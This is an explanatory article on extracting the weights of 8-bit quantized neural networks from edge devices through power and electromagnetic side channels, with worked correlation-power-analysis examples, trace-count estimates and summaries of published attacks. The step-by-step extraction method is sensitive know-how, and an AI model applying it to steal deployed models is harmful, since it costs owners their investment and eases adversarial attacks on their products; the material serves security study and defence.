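# Recovering the weights of quantized neural networks from edge devices through side channels, and how accurate the recovered models are

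## What is a quantized edge model, and what can a side channel reveal about it?

A quantized neural network is a trained network that stores its weights and activations (the numbers passing from one layer to the next) as low-precision integers, usually 8 bits wide, together with scale factors that convert the integers back into approximate real numbers. Manufacturers build such networks into cameras, drones, phones and microcontrollers. While the chip computes, its power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles, and a person who has the device can record these variations and try to work out the weights from them. A side channel is any physical by-product of computation that depends on the data, such as power draw, electromagnetic emission or timing. Side-channel attacks have a longer history in cryptography. In *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*, Peeters,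 Standaert and Quisquater date the first published power attacks to 1998 and the first electromagnetic ones to 2001, and note that both kinds have extracted secrets from cryptographic devices.

### Why the network sits on a device that someone else holds

*A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reasons for running a network on the device instead of sending data to a company's servers: constant communication uses power, the round trip adds delay, and sensitive data has to cross a network that may be insecure. A car, for example, cannot wait for a remote server to recognize a pedestrian. But running the model on the device also gives every buyer a copy of it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that cameras, drones and sensors are easy to reach with a probe,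 and cost-sensitive designs often have little tamper resistance.

Attackers usually have easier ways to get a model than physically measuring the device. A survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) describes an attacker who first unpacks the application and looks for the model file. If the file is encrypted, the attacker runs the program and looks for the decrypted copy in memory. The attacker turns to side channels or to querying the model only if secure hardware blocks that too. The first step is often enough. Xu and colleagues examined 16,500 Android apps in 2019 and used a search tool to extract 211 deep-learning models, of which developers had obfuscated 39.2% and encrypted 19.2%. A larger study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection. Physical measurement therefore matters most for products whose makers have protected both the file and the memory.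 These products may still be vulnerable because the chip has to compute with the true weights.

An inference framework, or runtime, is the software that runs a trained network on a device. OpenVINO, an open-source toolkit from Intel, optimizes networks and runs them on x86 and Arm processors, graphics processors and neural accelerators, according to Intel's *About OpenVINO*. Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in September 2024, when more than 100,000 apps on 2.7 billion devices used it, according to Google's *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024). The old packages still work, but Google adds new features only to LiteRT. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiles a trained network into an "engine", a program specialized for one configuration of an NVIDIA graphics processor. CMSIS-NN supplies neural-network routines for Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers and follows the integer format of TensorFlow Lite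 for Microcontrollers, according to Arm's *CMSIS NN Software Library*.

All four support 8-bit integers (INT8) for efficiency, not secrecy. Moving an 8-bit number from memory takes a quarter of the traffic of a 32-bit number. The resources needed for digital arithmetic also typically grow somewhere between linearly and quadratically with the number of bits, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021).

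### One neuron in an INT8 runtime

The conversion between integers and real numbers follows one formula:

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) sets out this scheme, which TensorFlow Lite adopted. The scale is a positive real number that gives the size of one integer step. The zero point is the integer that stands for the real value 0. Zero must be represented exactly because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros, and a rounding error there would repeat along every edge.

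Quantization details differ between runtimes. Jacob and colleagues used one scale for a whole array of weights. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* now allows a separate scale for each output channel of a convolution, fixes the zero point of the weights at 0, and restricts each stored weight to one of the 255 integers from −127 to 127. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* omits the zero point, so a real value is the integer times the scale.

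Take a neuron with three inputs. Training has given it the weights 0.503, −0.298 and 0.121 and a bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum) of 0.1. With a weight scale of 0.01, the weights become the integers 50, −30 and 12. The inputs are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0; with an input scale of 0.02 and a zero point of −10, they become 40, 15 and 90. The bias is a 32-bit integer whose scale is the product of the other two scales, 0.0002, so 0.1 becomes 500. The runtime multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products into a 32-bit accumulator, wide enough to hold a long sum without overflowing:

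| Step | Operation | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Second input | 15 × (−30) = −450 | 1,550 |
| Third input | 90 × 12 = 1,080 | 2,630 |
| Correction for the input zero point | 10 × (50 − 30 + 12) = 320 | 2,950 |
| Bias | 500 | 3,450 |

The correction is needed because the formula uses the input minus its zero point, but the chip multiplied the raw input. The correction depends only on constants, so the runtime can compute it in advance.

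To convert 3,450 back to 8 bits, the runtime multiplies it by the input scale times the weight scale, divided by the output scale. If the output scale is 0.01, this multiplier is 0.0002 / 0.01 = 0.02, and the result is 69. The multiplier is the only non-integer in the calculation, and Jacob and colleagues replace it with an integer multiplication followed by a bit shift. Adding an output zero point of −128 gives −59, which represents 0.01 × (−59 + 128) = 0.69. The same neuron in floating-point arithmetic gives 0.696.

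The last operation is the activation function, here ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In this example it needs no separate step, because the integer −128 already represents zero and the runtime raises anything lower to −128 to fit in 8 bits. If the accumulator had ended at −2,050, rescaling would have given −41 − 128 = −169, which the runtime would have raised to −128.

The intermediate totals in the table are partial sums, and they are the attacker's main target. The value 2,000 depends on a known input and one unknown weight, 1,550 depends on two weights, and so on. To predict these totals exactly, an attacker has to know the order in which the software adds. An implementation that loaded the correction and the bias first would produce totals of 2,820, 2,370 and 3,450 and reach the same answer. Public code helps with this. Arm's *CMSIS-NN Version 3.0.0* describes the library's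 8-bit functions as bit-exact to TensorFlow Lite, though Google accepts that other hardware may deviate slightly from its specification.

### Why power and emissions depend on the data

A digital chip represents each bit by the voltage on a tiny capacitance. Switching a bit from 0 to 1 draws current from the supply to charge the capacitance, while a bit that keeps its value draws almost none. Measurements of a chip's power therefore carry information about both its operations and its data, as *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains. The same currents produce changing magnetic fields, which a small antenna near the chip can pick up. A recording of either signal during one run of the computation is called a trace.

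To get from a trace to a number, the attacker needs a leakage model, a formula that predicts the measured signal from the value being processed. Two simple models dominate. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of bits set to 1 in its binary form. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits in which they differ, and so the number that must flip when one replaces the other. In the example above, the accumulator goes from 2,000 (binary 11111010000) to 1,550 (binary 11000001110). Their Hamming weights are 6 and 5, and the Hamming distance between them is 7. A typical leakage model then has the form

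signal = a × (number of bits) + b + noise

where a and b are constants of the device and the measuring equipment. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, used the Hamming distance from an unknown but constant earlier state of the circuit. When that earlier state is all zeros, the distance equals the Hamming weight. Peeters and colleagues note that analysts usually apply both models to power and electromagnetic signals alike.

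Both models are crude because they assume that every bit contributes equally to the signal and treat the rest of the chip's activity as noise. Even without noise, a single measurement would not identify a weight. With an input of 40, first weights of 50 and 49 give 2,000 and 1,960, which both have a Hamming weight of 6. With an input of 41, the results are 2,050 and 2,009, which have Hamming weights of 2 and 8. Attackers therefore record many runs with different inputs and keep the guess whose predictions correlate best with the traces, a method called correlation power analysis.

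### What attackers assume

Published attacks start from very different assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare. In *SoK*, a survey of neural-network extraction through physical side channels, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) sorted 27 attacks by the attacker's goal and prior knowledge, the type of network, the hardware and the method of analysis.

The attacker may want the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), the parameters (weights and biases) or the user's input. To recover the architecture, attackers mostly examine the shape of the traces, since different types of layer leave different patterns, and fill the gaps with knowledge of common network designs. Parameter attacks all apply statistical methods, such as correlation power analysis, to many traces. They also require knowing the architecture, because otherwise the attacker cannot tell which sums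 the chip is computing. Input attacks use similar statistics or recover only partial information, such as the outline of an image.

Eleven of the taxonomy's 27 entries recover parameters. Only four of those target 8-bit integer (INT8) weights, all on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. The other seven target binary weights, which take one of two values, or floating-point weights. As of 2024, the taxonomy listed no recovery of INT8 weights from a microcontroller or a graphics processor.

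In the survey's basic threat model, the attacker can get close to the device, record and analyse traces, and use an identical second device for profiling, which means learning how this type of chip leaks. The target has no countermeasures. In a parameter attack, the attacker also knows the input values, usually the architecture, and sometimes the hardware design.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker can get close to the device, since any customer can. It is plausible that a cheap camera has no countermeasures, but much less so for a product whose maker has planned for this attack. An attacker can easily buy a second device for profiling if the product is on general sale, but profiling works best when the attacker can load chosen weights onto that device, and locked firmware may prevent this.

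Side-channel research typically assumes that the attacker knows the model's inputs. Horváth and colleagues stress that the attack needs their exact values, which are hard to obtain on a finished product. The owner of a camera can hold a picture in front of the lens, but the sensor and the software that crops and normalizes the image determine which integers enter the first layer. Some attacks require even more control because the attacker must be able to choose the inputs freely.

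The assumption that an attacker knows the architecture is easier to justify, because many companies use standard designs and traces can reveal the layers. Detailed knowledge of the hardware is the hardest assumption to justify for a proprietary accelerator, and only two of the eleven parameter attacks in the taxonomy make it. Joud and colleagues consider an attacker who starts with neither the architecture nor the parameters more realistic. Horváth and colleagues complain that researchers rarely examine such assumptions critically.

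### What counts as a successful copy

An attacker can copy a network by recovering its original weights one by one, or by sending the device many inputs and training a new network, called a substitute, to imitate its answers. A substitute may perform well while sharing no weights with the original. The side-channel attacks described here aim to recover the exact weights. Exact recovery does not always require a probe. Joud and colleagues describe mathematical attacks that reconstruct the weights of ReLU networks from carefully chosen queries alone, first for networks with a single hidden layer and later for deeper ones.

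Three measures describe how accurate a recovered model is, and papers do not always report the same one. The weight-recovery rate is the share of weights that the attacker recovers exactly. Task accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer on test data. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the original and the copy each misclassify 10 images out of 100, with no errors on the same image, both have a task accuracy of 90%, but they disagree on 20 images, so the fidelity is 80%. An attacker who wants to sell the copy needs high task accuracy, while one who wants to study the original's mistakes needs high fidelity.

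Neither follows directly from the weight-recovery rate. In a network with a million weights, a rate of 99% leaves 10,000 wrong, which may hardly matter if each is off by one step but could ruin the model if each has the wrong sign. Even with a rate of 100%, the attacker also needs the biases and scales to make a working copy. Horváth and colleagues tested a related measure, the correlation between the altered and original weights, by adding random errors to the weights of several image classifiers in simulation. They found that even very closely correlated weights could produce a poor classifier.

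The owner's most obvious loss is financial, because a competitor with a working copy does not have to spend what the owner spent on data, engineering and training. Updating the device afterwards does not undo this, since the attacker keeps the earlier model and can train it further. The theft also weakens security, because the weights let the attacker inspect every internal calculation (white-box access) instead of only inputs and outputs (black-box access). This makes it easier to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer. Nayan and colleagues warn that a leaked model could help someone get past a check such as face authentication. Horváth and colleagues expect even weights with some errors to remain useful for such attacks.

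Researchers disagree about whether recovered weights help with membership inference, which determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Horváth and colleagues list it among the attacks that recovered weights assist. Joud and colleagues conclude that white-box access, which includes the weights, brings no advantage because the best possible attack needs only the model's loss, a measure of its error on the record. Whether an attacker needs the weights to calculate the loss depends largely on what the device outputs. If it returns full probabilities, an attacker who knows the correct label can calculate the loss without the weights. If it returns only a label, the weights would let the attacker calculate the loss, although some attacks work with labels alone.

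## How is a single 8-bit weight recovered from measurements?

Correlation power analysis recovers a weight by trying every value it could have. The attacker knows the input x and knows that the chip will at some moment multiply it by the secret weight w. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, from −128 to 127 (255 in runtimes that follow Google's specification, which excludes −128). For each value, the attacker can compute the product and count its 1 bits to predict how the signal should rise and fall from one input to the next.

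### Ranking the 256 candidates

Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, set out the procedure for 8-bit weights, which they tested on simulated traces:

1. Run the network on M different inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_M and record the leakage l₁, l₂, …, l_M of the multiplication.
2. For one candidate weight, multiply it by each of the M inputs.
3. Take the Hamming weight of each product as the predicted leakage h₁, h₂, …, h_M.
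4. Compute Pearson's correlation r between the predictions and the measurements.
5. Repeat for all 256 candidates and keep the one with the highest absolute correlation.

With h̄ and l̄ as the averages of the predictions and the measurements, the correlation is

r = Σ (hⱼ − h̄)(lⱼ − l̄) / √[ Σ (hⱼ − h̄)² × Σ (lⱼ − l̄)² ]

where each sum runs over the M inputs. The result lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset in the signal, and the denominator removes its scale, so the attacker does not need to know how many millivolts one bit is worth. The absolute value matters because the measuring circuit may turn the signal upside down. In the experiments of *Guess My Weight* (2026), which measured the power draw of floating-point multiplications, the correlation with the Hamming weight was negative at all five of the most informative moments, with an absolute value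 between 0.74 and 0.93.

A real trace contains hundreds or thousands of samples, and the attacker rarely knows which one coincides with the multiplication. Attackers therefore usually compute the correlation at every sample in a plausible stretch of the trace. Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, did this with 100,000 measured traces of 334 samples each, producing a table of 256 × 334 correlations for one weight. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) reduces noise from the rest of the computation by keeping all the network's inputs fixed except the one that the target weight multiplies.

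The Hamming weight is the right prediction only for some hardware. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) used it for two microcontrollers because such chips reset the data bus to all zeros before each instruction. For a register that still holds an older value, the Hamming distance between the old and new values usually fits better.

### A worked example without noise

Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker feeds in the inputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11. If the device leaks exactly the Hamming weight, the measurements are 2, 2, 4, 3 and 2:

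| Input | Product with 3 | In binary | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 4 |
| 7 | 21 | 10101 | 3 |
| 11 | 33 | 100001 | 2 |

The attacker now makes the same calculation for every candidate. Five of the 256 rows look like this, with products stored in 16 bits:

| Candidate | Predicted leakages | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 2 | 1 |
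| 5 | 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 | −0.29 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 2 | 1 |
| −3 | 15, 15, 13, 14, 15 | −1 |

For candidate 5, the average prediction is 3.4 and the average measurement is 2.6. The products of the deviations add up to −1.2 and the squared deviations to 5.2 and 3.2, so the correlation is −1.2 / √(5.2 × 3.2), or about −0.29. Candidates 5 and 7 are clearly wrong. Candidates 6 and −3 are also wrong, but their correlations are as large in absolute value as that of the true weight.

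### Why some candidates tie

Candidate 6 ties with 3 because doubling a binary number moves its bits one place to the left and adds a zero at the end. The products 15 (1111) and 30 (11110) both contain four 1s. Candidates 12, 24, 48 and 96 tie with them for the same reason. With non-negative inputs, the 127 positive candidates therefore fall into 64 groups, one for each odd number, and no number of traces can separate the members of a group by the Hamming weights of their products. The 32 odd numbers above 64 are alone in their groups because doubling them would exceed the signed 8-bit range.

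Negative numbers behave differently because computers store them in two's complement, in which −v is v with every bit inverted, plus 1. In 16 bits, 3 is fourteen 0s followed by 11, while −3 is fourteen 1s followed by 01. A small positive product has few 1 bits and a small negative one has many, and the predictions for a negative weight fall where those for its positive counterpart rise. The correlation in the table is exactly −1 only because all the inputs are odd. An even product ends in one or more 0s, so negating it changes the number of 1 bits by a different rule. Adding the single input 2 to the five above weakens the correlation for −3 to −0.88. Adding inputs does not separate −6 from −3, however, because the predictions for −6 are always exactly one bit lower and correlation ignores a constant difference.

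To break such ties, Jap and colleagues take the candidates with the highest absolute correlation and choose the one whose predictions add up to nearly the same total as the measurements. In the example, the measurements add up to 13, while the predictions add up to 72 for −3 and 67 for −6, so the rule rejects both. It would also reject −6 if the true weight were −3. But each prediction for 3 is identical to the one for 6, so the rule can't distinguish them. The rule also requires measurements in units of bits. A simulation supplies these, but an attacker with an oscilloscope would first have to find out which voltage corresponds to one bit and which to none.

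Using both positive and negative inputs helps a little, because doubling a negative product removes a leading 1 and adds a trailing 0, which lowers its Hamming weight by one. If the attacker adds the inputs −1, −3, −5, −7 and −11 to the example, the correlation for candidate 6 falls from 1 to about 0.9999. That drop is enough to rule out candidate 6 in theory, but it would be too small to detect on a real device.

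### When bits leak unequally

The Hamming weight treats every bit alike. On a chip, the wire for one bit may be longer than its neighbour or drive more circuitry, and then switching it draws more current. The stochastic leakage model gives each bit its own coefficient:

signal = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁ + noise

where v₀ is the lowest bit of the value, v₁ the next, and so on. If all the coefficients are 1, the formula reduces to the Hamming weight plus noise. Jap and colleagues drew their coefficients from normal distributions with variances of 0.09 and 1, which they based on preliminary tests of several boards. With an average of 1 and a variance of 1, about one bit in six has a negative coefficient, so setting it lowers the signal.

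When bits contribute unequally to the signal, an attacker who knows each bit's coefficient can distinguish 3 from 6, because their products use different wires. Suppose the seven lowest bits have the coefficients 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0, 0.7 and 1.3. The true weight 3 then produces the signals 1.9, 2.0, 4.0, 2.7 and 1.5. The attacker predicts these same values for candidate 3, which gives a correlation of 1. The predictions for candidate 6 are 2.0, 2.1, 4.2, 3.0 and 2.4, which correlate at only 0.94. An attacker who does not know the coefficients still has to count bits, which gives the same predictions for 3 and 6. Both candidates then correlate at 0.98 and remain tied.

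To learn the coefficients, the attacker must profile the second device, where they know every bit of the product and can fit the coefficients to the recorded signals by linear regression. Profiling can also record the absolute level of the signal, which correlation discards. *Guess My Weight* sorted profiling traces by the Hamming weight of the product and built a template, a statistical description of the expected signal, for each class. The average signal changed almost linearly with the Hamming weight, so an attacker could extrapolate to classes missing from the profiling data. An attacker can use the signal's level as well as its shape to tell a product with 2 set bits from one with 15.

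On complex chips, much of the profiling work is finding which calculation to target and when it happens. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, attacked networks on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers with a graphics processor. They disassembled the TensorRT-generated program to see which sums it computed. They then recorded two sets of traces on the profiling device, one with a fixed weight and one with that weight changed at random. The weight leaked at the moments when the two sets differed statistically.

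In a hardware experiment, Li and colleagues found that profiling can make 8-bit weights much easier to recover. They built a 3 × 3 grid of multipliers on an FPGA and tried to recover its nine weights. A conventional attack and a simpler template attack recovered only 30% of the weights after 460,000 traces. When they profiled the grid column by column, they recovered all nine with 40,000 traces. Their attacker had full access to an identical device and knew the hardware design, which is unlikely when attacking a commercial accelerator.

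### How noise and the number of traces trade off

Noise lowers the correlation of the correct candidate, and more traces make a low correlation easier to recognize. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the part of the signal that the attacker can predict, divided by the variance of everything else. If the leakage model is right and the noise has nothing to do with the inputs, the correct candidate has an expected correlation of

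r = 1 / √(1 + 1/SNR)

The correct candidate's expected correlation is 0.30 at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.1, and 0.10 at an SNR of 0.01. A candidate whose predictions are unrelated to the signal has an expected correlation of 0, but with N traces its measured correlation scatters around 0 by roughly 1/√N. The correct candidate's correlation reaches four times this scatter after about 16 × (1 + 1/SNR) traces, which is 176 at an SNR of 0.1 and 1,616 at an SNR of 0.01. When noise dominates, ten times the noise variance requires about ten times as many traces. The attacker can also repeat each input and average the recordings, which reduces the noise variance before the correlation step but increases the number of traces per input by the same factor.

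These figures are optimistic because wrong candidates usually correlate with the signal too. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured an FPGA with a single 8-bit multiplier, slowed to 1 MHz to make measurement easier. The correct guess reached a correlation of about 0.79 and the best wrong guess 0.77. They needed about 20,000 traces to reliably distinguish the correct guess, whereas a few dozen would have been enough if the wrong guesses had zero correlation. On the much busier graphics processor of the Jetson Orin Nano, Horvath and colleagues needed about 300,000 traces on average for an 8-bit weight.

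In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated attacks on a small image classifier with 16-bit floating-point weights, varying the amount of noise. Without noise, 5,000 traces produced a copy as accurate as the original. The attack needed about 200,000 traces when the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, and about 400,000 when it was 8 bits. With a standard deviation of 16 bits, even 800,000 traces were too few. To match the BarraCUDA attack's success rate on real hardware, they had to assume a standard deviation of about 850 bits, although the signal varies by only a few bits. Correlation can still find a weight with that much noise, but it takes millions of traces.

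Some interference does not average out. Accelerators often multiply one input by many weights at once, so the activity of the neighbouring multipliers depends on the same input as the target. Brosch and colleagues found in simulation that from about 15 parallel multipliers onwards, a wrong guess correlated better than the correct one, even with no measurement noise. On their FPGA, this happened with eight multipliers and 100,000 traces. Collecting more traces does not correct the ranking, so the attacker has to improve the signal itself, for instance with a small electromagnetic probe that picks up only a few of the multipliers.

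### From one product to a whole neuron

Attacks on real devices seldom rely on the isolated product. Many chips multiply and add in one operation, so the product never reaches a register on its own, and where it does, the doubling problem makes it a poor target. Attackers use the partial sums instead. Horvath and colleagues write the sum after weight number j as

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

If the attacker knows the previous sum sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ, only wⱼ is unknown, and it again has 256 candidates. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the new sum and predicts either its Hamming weight or its Hamming distance from the previous sum. Once the attacker has chosen wⱼ, the sum sⱼ is known for every trace and becomes the starting point for the next weight. Recovering all the weights at once from the finished sum would be infeasible, because a filter with nine weights has 256⁹, or about 5 ×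 10²¹, possible combinations. Recovering them one after another takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, all of which can use the same set of traces.

The previous sum also separates most candidates that tie on the product alone. Take the weight 3 and the five inputs from before, but let the attacker already know that the preceding weight is 5 and that its inputs were 2, 1, 4, 3 and 6:

| Previous sum | Input | New sum if w = 3 | Hamming weight | New sum if w = 6 | Hamming weight |
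|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 23 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 35 | 3 | 50 | 3 |
| 15 | 7 | 36 | 2 | 57 | 4 |
| 30 | 11 | 63 | 6 | 96 | 2 |

Candidate 6 now correlates at −0.46 instead of 1, because adding the previous sum causes carries that rearrange the bits. Weights of zero also become recoverable. On its own, a product with zero never changes, so the correlation formula divides by zero. In a running sum, a weight of zero should leave the register at its previous value, which the attacker can check.

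The first weight of each neuron is still hard to recover because nothing precedes it. On an FPGA with three multipliers in a column, Li and colleagues could not identify the first weight directly with 100,000 traces, but they could clearly identify the second and third once they assumed its value. They traced the failure to strong correlations between the predictions for different candidates when the circuit only multiplies. The first weight was 120, which is 15 doubled three times, so 15, 30 and 60 predict almost the same switching. They eventually recovered all three weights with 20,000 traces by using how later sums depend on earlier weights. Brosch and colleagues also failed to recover the first weight from the first product, because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment and masked the signal. They instead guessed the first two weights together, which means testing 65,536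 combinations instead of 256, and could then continue one weight at a time.

Guessing two weights together does not always remove the doubling ambiguity. If the true pair is 5 and 3, the pair 10 and 6 doubles every partial sum and, as long as the sums are not negative, leaves every Hamming weight unchanged. An attacker who wrongly chooses 10 will then find 6. The attacker can detect the error if a later weight is larger than 63, because its double does not fit in 8 bits, or if the accumulator starts from a known nonzero value, because that value does not double with the weights.

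Other mistakes show up sooner. If the attacker takes the first weight to be 4 instead of 5, the correct second weight in the example correlates at only 0.46. Integer addition does not round, so the error stays in every later sum of that neuron. In the floating-point networks that Qaiss and colleagues simulated, rounding removed most small errors within a few additions. They also found that when a layer's recovery failed, the best candidate's lead over the others shrank noticeably, so the attacker can tell where to stop trusting the results.

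Once the attacker has recovered all the weights in the first layer, they can calculate its outputs (given its biases and scales), which are the inputs to the second layer, and repeat the attack there. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated this on a trained 11-layer floating-point image classifier, without any noise, 500 traces were enough for an approximate recovery of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attacker controls the inputs to deeper layers only indirectly, and these inputs vary less and less as the network reduces an image to a category. If an input is zero in every trace, its weight never affects the sum and can't be measured. These results contradict Batina and colleagues, who recovered networks on microcontrollers in this way and expected the effort to grow only in proportion to the number of weights. They also contradict Horvath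 and colleagues, who saw no reason why deeper layers with 16-bit floating-point weights should need more traces. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer networks and suggest that these may be easier to attack. However, Horvath and colleagues expected deeper layers with 8-bit weights to need more traces, because some chips sum four products in a single step and the attacker then has to guess four weights at once.

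## Does quantization make weights harder or easier to recover?

Quantization discards information, which can make it look like a form of protection. With a scale of 0.01, a trained weight of 0.503 becomes the integer 50, as does every other number between 0.495 and 0.505. About 250,000 different 32-bit floating-point numbers lie in that interval, and no measurement of the device can show which one the developer started from.

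However, the attacker does not need the original weight, because the device computes with the rounded integer. In the earlier example neuron, a copy with the same integers, bias and scales outputs 0.69, as the device does, while the unrounded weights would give 0.696. The integers are therefore the better target for anyone who wants to clone the product.

Quantization does not keep a model confidential, because it leaves an attacker with everything needed to run the model. The manufacturer rounds the weights before shipping and stores the complete result on the device. Unlike encrypted weights, the rounded weights can be used without a key. A thief who recovers them gets a model that can do everything the customer's device can, though the owner's high-precision version is often slightly more accurate.

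Quantization therefore does not keep the weights secret, but the evidence is mixed on whether it makes them easier or harder to extract than floating-point weights.

### How many values a weight can take

The usual argument that quantization helps the attacker rests on the number of candidates for each weight:

| Format | Possible values of one weight | Equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 1 |
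| INT8 | 256 | 8 |
| Half precision (16-bit floating point), from −5 to 5 | about 35,000 | about 15 |
| Single precision (32-bit floating point) | about 4.3 billion | 32 |

In their simulations, Qaiss and colleagues searched the range from −5 to 5, as earlier attacks had. Limiting the range shrinks the search less than one might expect, because floating-point numbers are more densely spaced near zero. About half of all single-precision bit patterns represent numbers between −2 and 2.

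Quantization reduces the computing time needed to test every possible value of a weight, because there are fewer values to test. With 1,000 traces, correlation power analysis needs 256,000 predictions for an INT8 weight and 4.3 trillion for a single-precision weight.

Fewer candidates also leave less room for coincidence. Among K wrong candidates unrelated to the signal, the luckiest reaches a correlation of about √(2 ln K / N) with N traces. If the correct candidate has a correlation of r, it stands out once

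N > 2 ln K / r²

For r = 0.1, that means about 1,100 traces with 256 candidates and about 4,400 with 4.3 billion. There are almost 17 million times as many candidates but only four times as many traces, because the number of traces depends on the logarithm of K, and therefore on the number of bits. The formula is only a rough guide, since many wrong candidates resemble the correct one, but it shows why comparing the numbers of candidates exaggerates how much easier integers are to attack.

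An attacker can also avoid testing all 4.3 billion values. A single-precision number consists of a sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set its size, and 23 fraction bits that set its digits. An 8-bit microcontroller must store the 32 bits of a product in four one-byte registers, and Batina and colleagues attacked each byte separately. An attacker can first try the 128 combinations of the seven leading fraction bits and then the 512 combinations of sign and exponent, so the top half of the number takes 640 guesses instead of 65,536. The remaining 16 fraction bits change the weight by less than 1%.

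### Recovering floating-point weights

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) aimed to recover approximate weights from the electromagnetic emissions of two microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3. They assumed that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and tested values in steps of 0.01. This gives about 1,000 candidates per weight, only four times as many as for INT8. INT8 values covering the same range would be about 0.04 apart, so their steps were finer than INT8 can represent.

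A small error in a recovered floating-point weight does little harm. In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. Batina and colleagues argue that this tolerance for error can make a network easier to attack than a cipher, where a key with one wrong bit is useless.

The copied networks performed almost as well as the originals. For a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits, Batina and colleagues report a task accuracy of 98.16% for the original and 98.15% for the copy, with an average weight error of 0.0025. They measured this on real hardware, but they don't report how often the two networks' predictions matched.

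The same work includes an 8-bit convolutional image classifier that ran on a Cortex-M3 with Arm's CMSIS-NN library. The original's accuracy was 78.47% and the copy's was 78.11%, so at least some of the recovered parameters must have been wrong. Identifying an 8-bit weight took about 10,000 traces when the software converted each product to 8 bits immediately, and about 50,000 when it stored the product in a wider variable. Several hundred were enough for the floating-point weights.

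In this experiment, the quantized network was harder to copy. But the 8-bit network also had a different structure and ran on an optimized library instead of simple C code. The result still shows that having only 256 candidates for each weight does not guarantee an easy attack.

Researchers also dispute how much of these networks the attack recovered. Qaiss and colleagues count *CSI NN* among the attacks that recovered only a few weights from the early layers of small models, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy figures for whole networks. Horváth and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy does not count the attack on the 8-bit network as a recovery of INT8 weights.

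*Guess My Weight* shows that an attacker can recover a single-precision weight exactly, down to its last bit. The researchers first profiled a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with 50,000 traces from 500 randomly generated sets of weights. They then searched for an unknown weight in three stages, comparing more bits of the product each time:

| Stage | Values tested | Candidates | Bits of the product compared |
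|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −2 to 2 in steps of 0.0001 | 40,001 | 17 |
| Fine | Around the six best results, in steps of 0.000001 | 1,206 | 23 |
| Exact | Neighbouring floating-point numbers, their negatives and their power-of-two multiples | 22,550 | 32 |

The search tested fewer than 64,000 candidates instead of 4.3 billion. The coarse stage works because a guess close to the true weight gives a product with nearly the same leading bits. The remaining bits act as noise until the guess is close enough to use them. The true weight was the representable number nearest to 1.43. The fine stage ended 33 representable steps below it, and the exact stage found it. Over 100 repetitions with randomly drawn traces, the success rate was 64% with 38 traces, 99% with 171 and 100% with 263 or more.

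The last few bits of a 32-bit weight were easy to recover. In one run, seven traces were enough to rule out all 1,024 of the closest neighbouring values. The hardest values to rule out were a half, a quarter, a sixteenth and a 256th of the true weight, which have the same fraction bits but a different exponent, and these took 446 traces. The extra precision of a 32-bit weight therefore gave it very little protection in this experiment.

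The attack covered only the first weight of the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input directly. The researchers profiled and attacked the same board, so they didn't have to deal with differences between two chips of the same type. Their firmware multiplied floating-point numbers in software, although the chip has dedicated hardware for this. The software needs many instructions per multiplication, and the product leaked at several moments. The dedicated hardware might leak less, and an INT8 weight on the same board might have needed fewer traces, but the researchers tested neither.

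### Recovering fixed-point weights

Fixed-point networks are similar to INT8 networks, but they store each number as an integer with a set position for the binary point, which is equivalent to using a power of two as the scale. In *BLACKJACK*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) attacked an unprotected fixed-point network on an Arm Cortex-M0+ microcontroller as a baseline for a defence that shuffles the order of operations. The network had 32 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 5 outputs, and they recovered all 370 weights exactly from 100 power traces.

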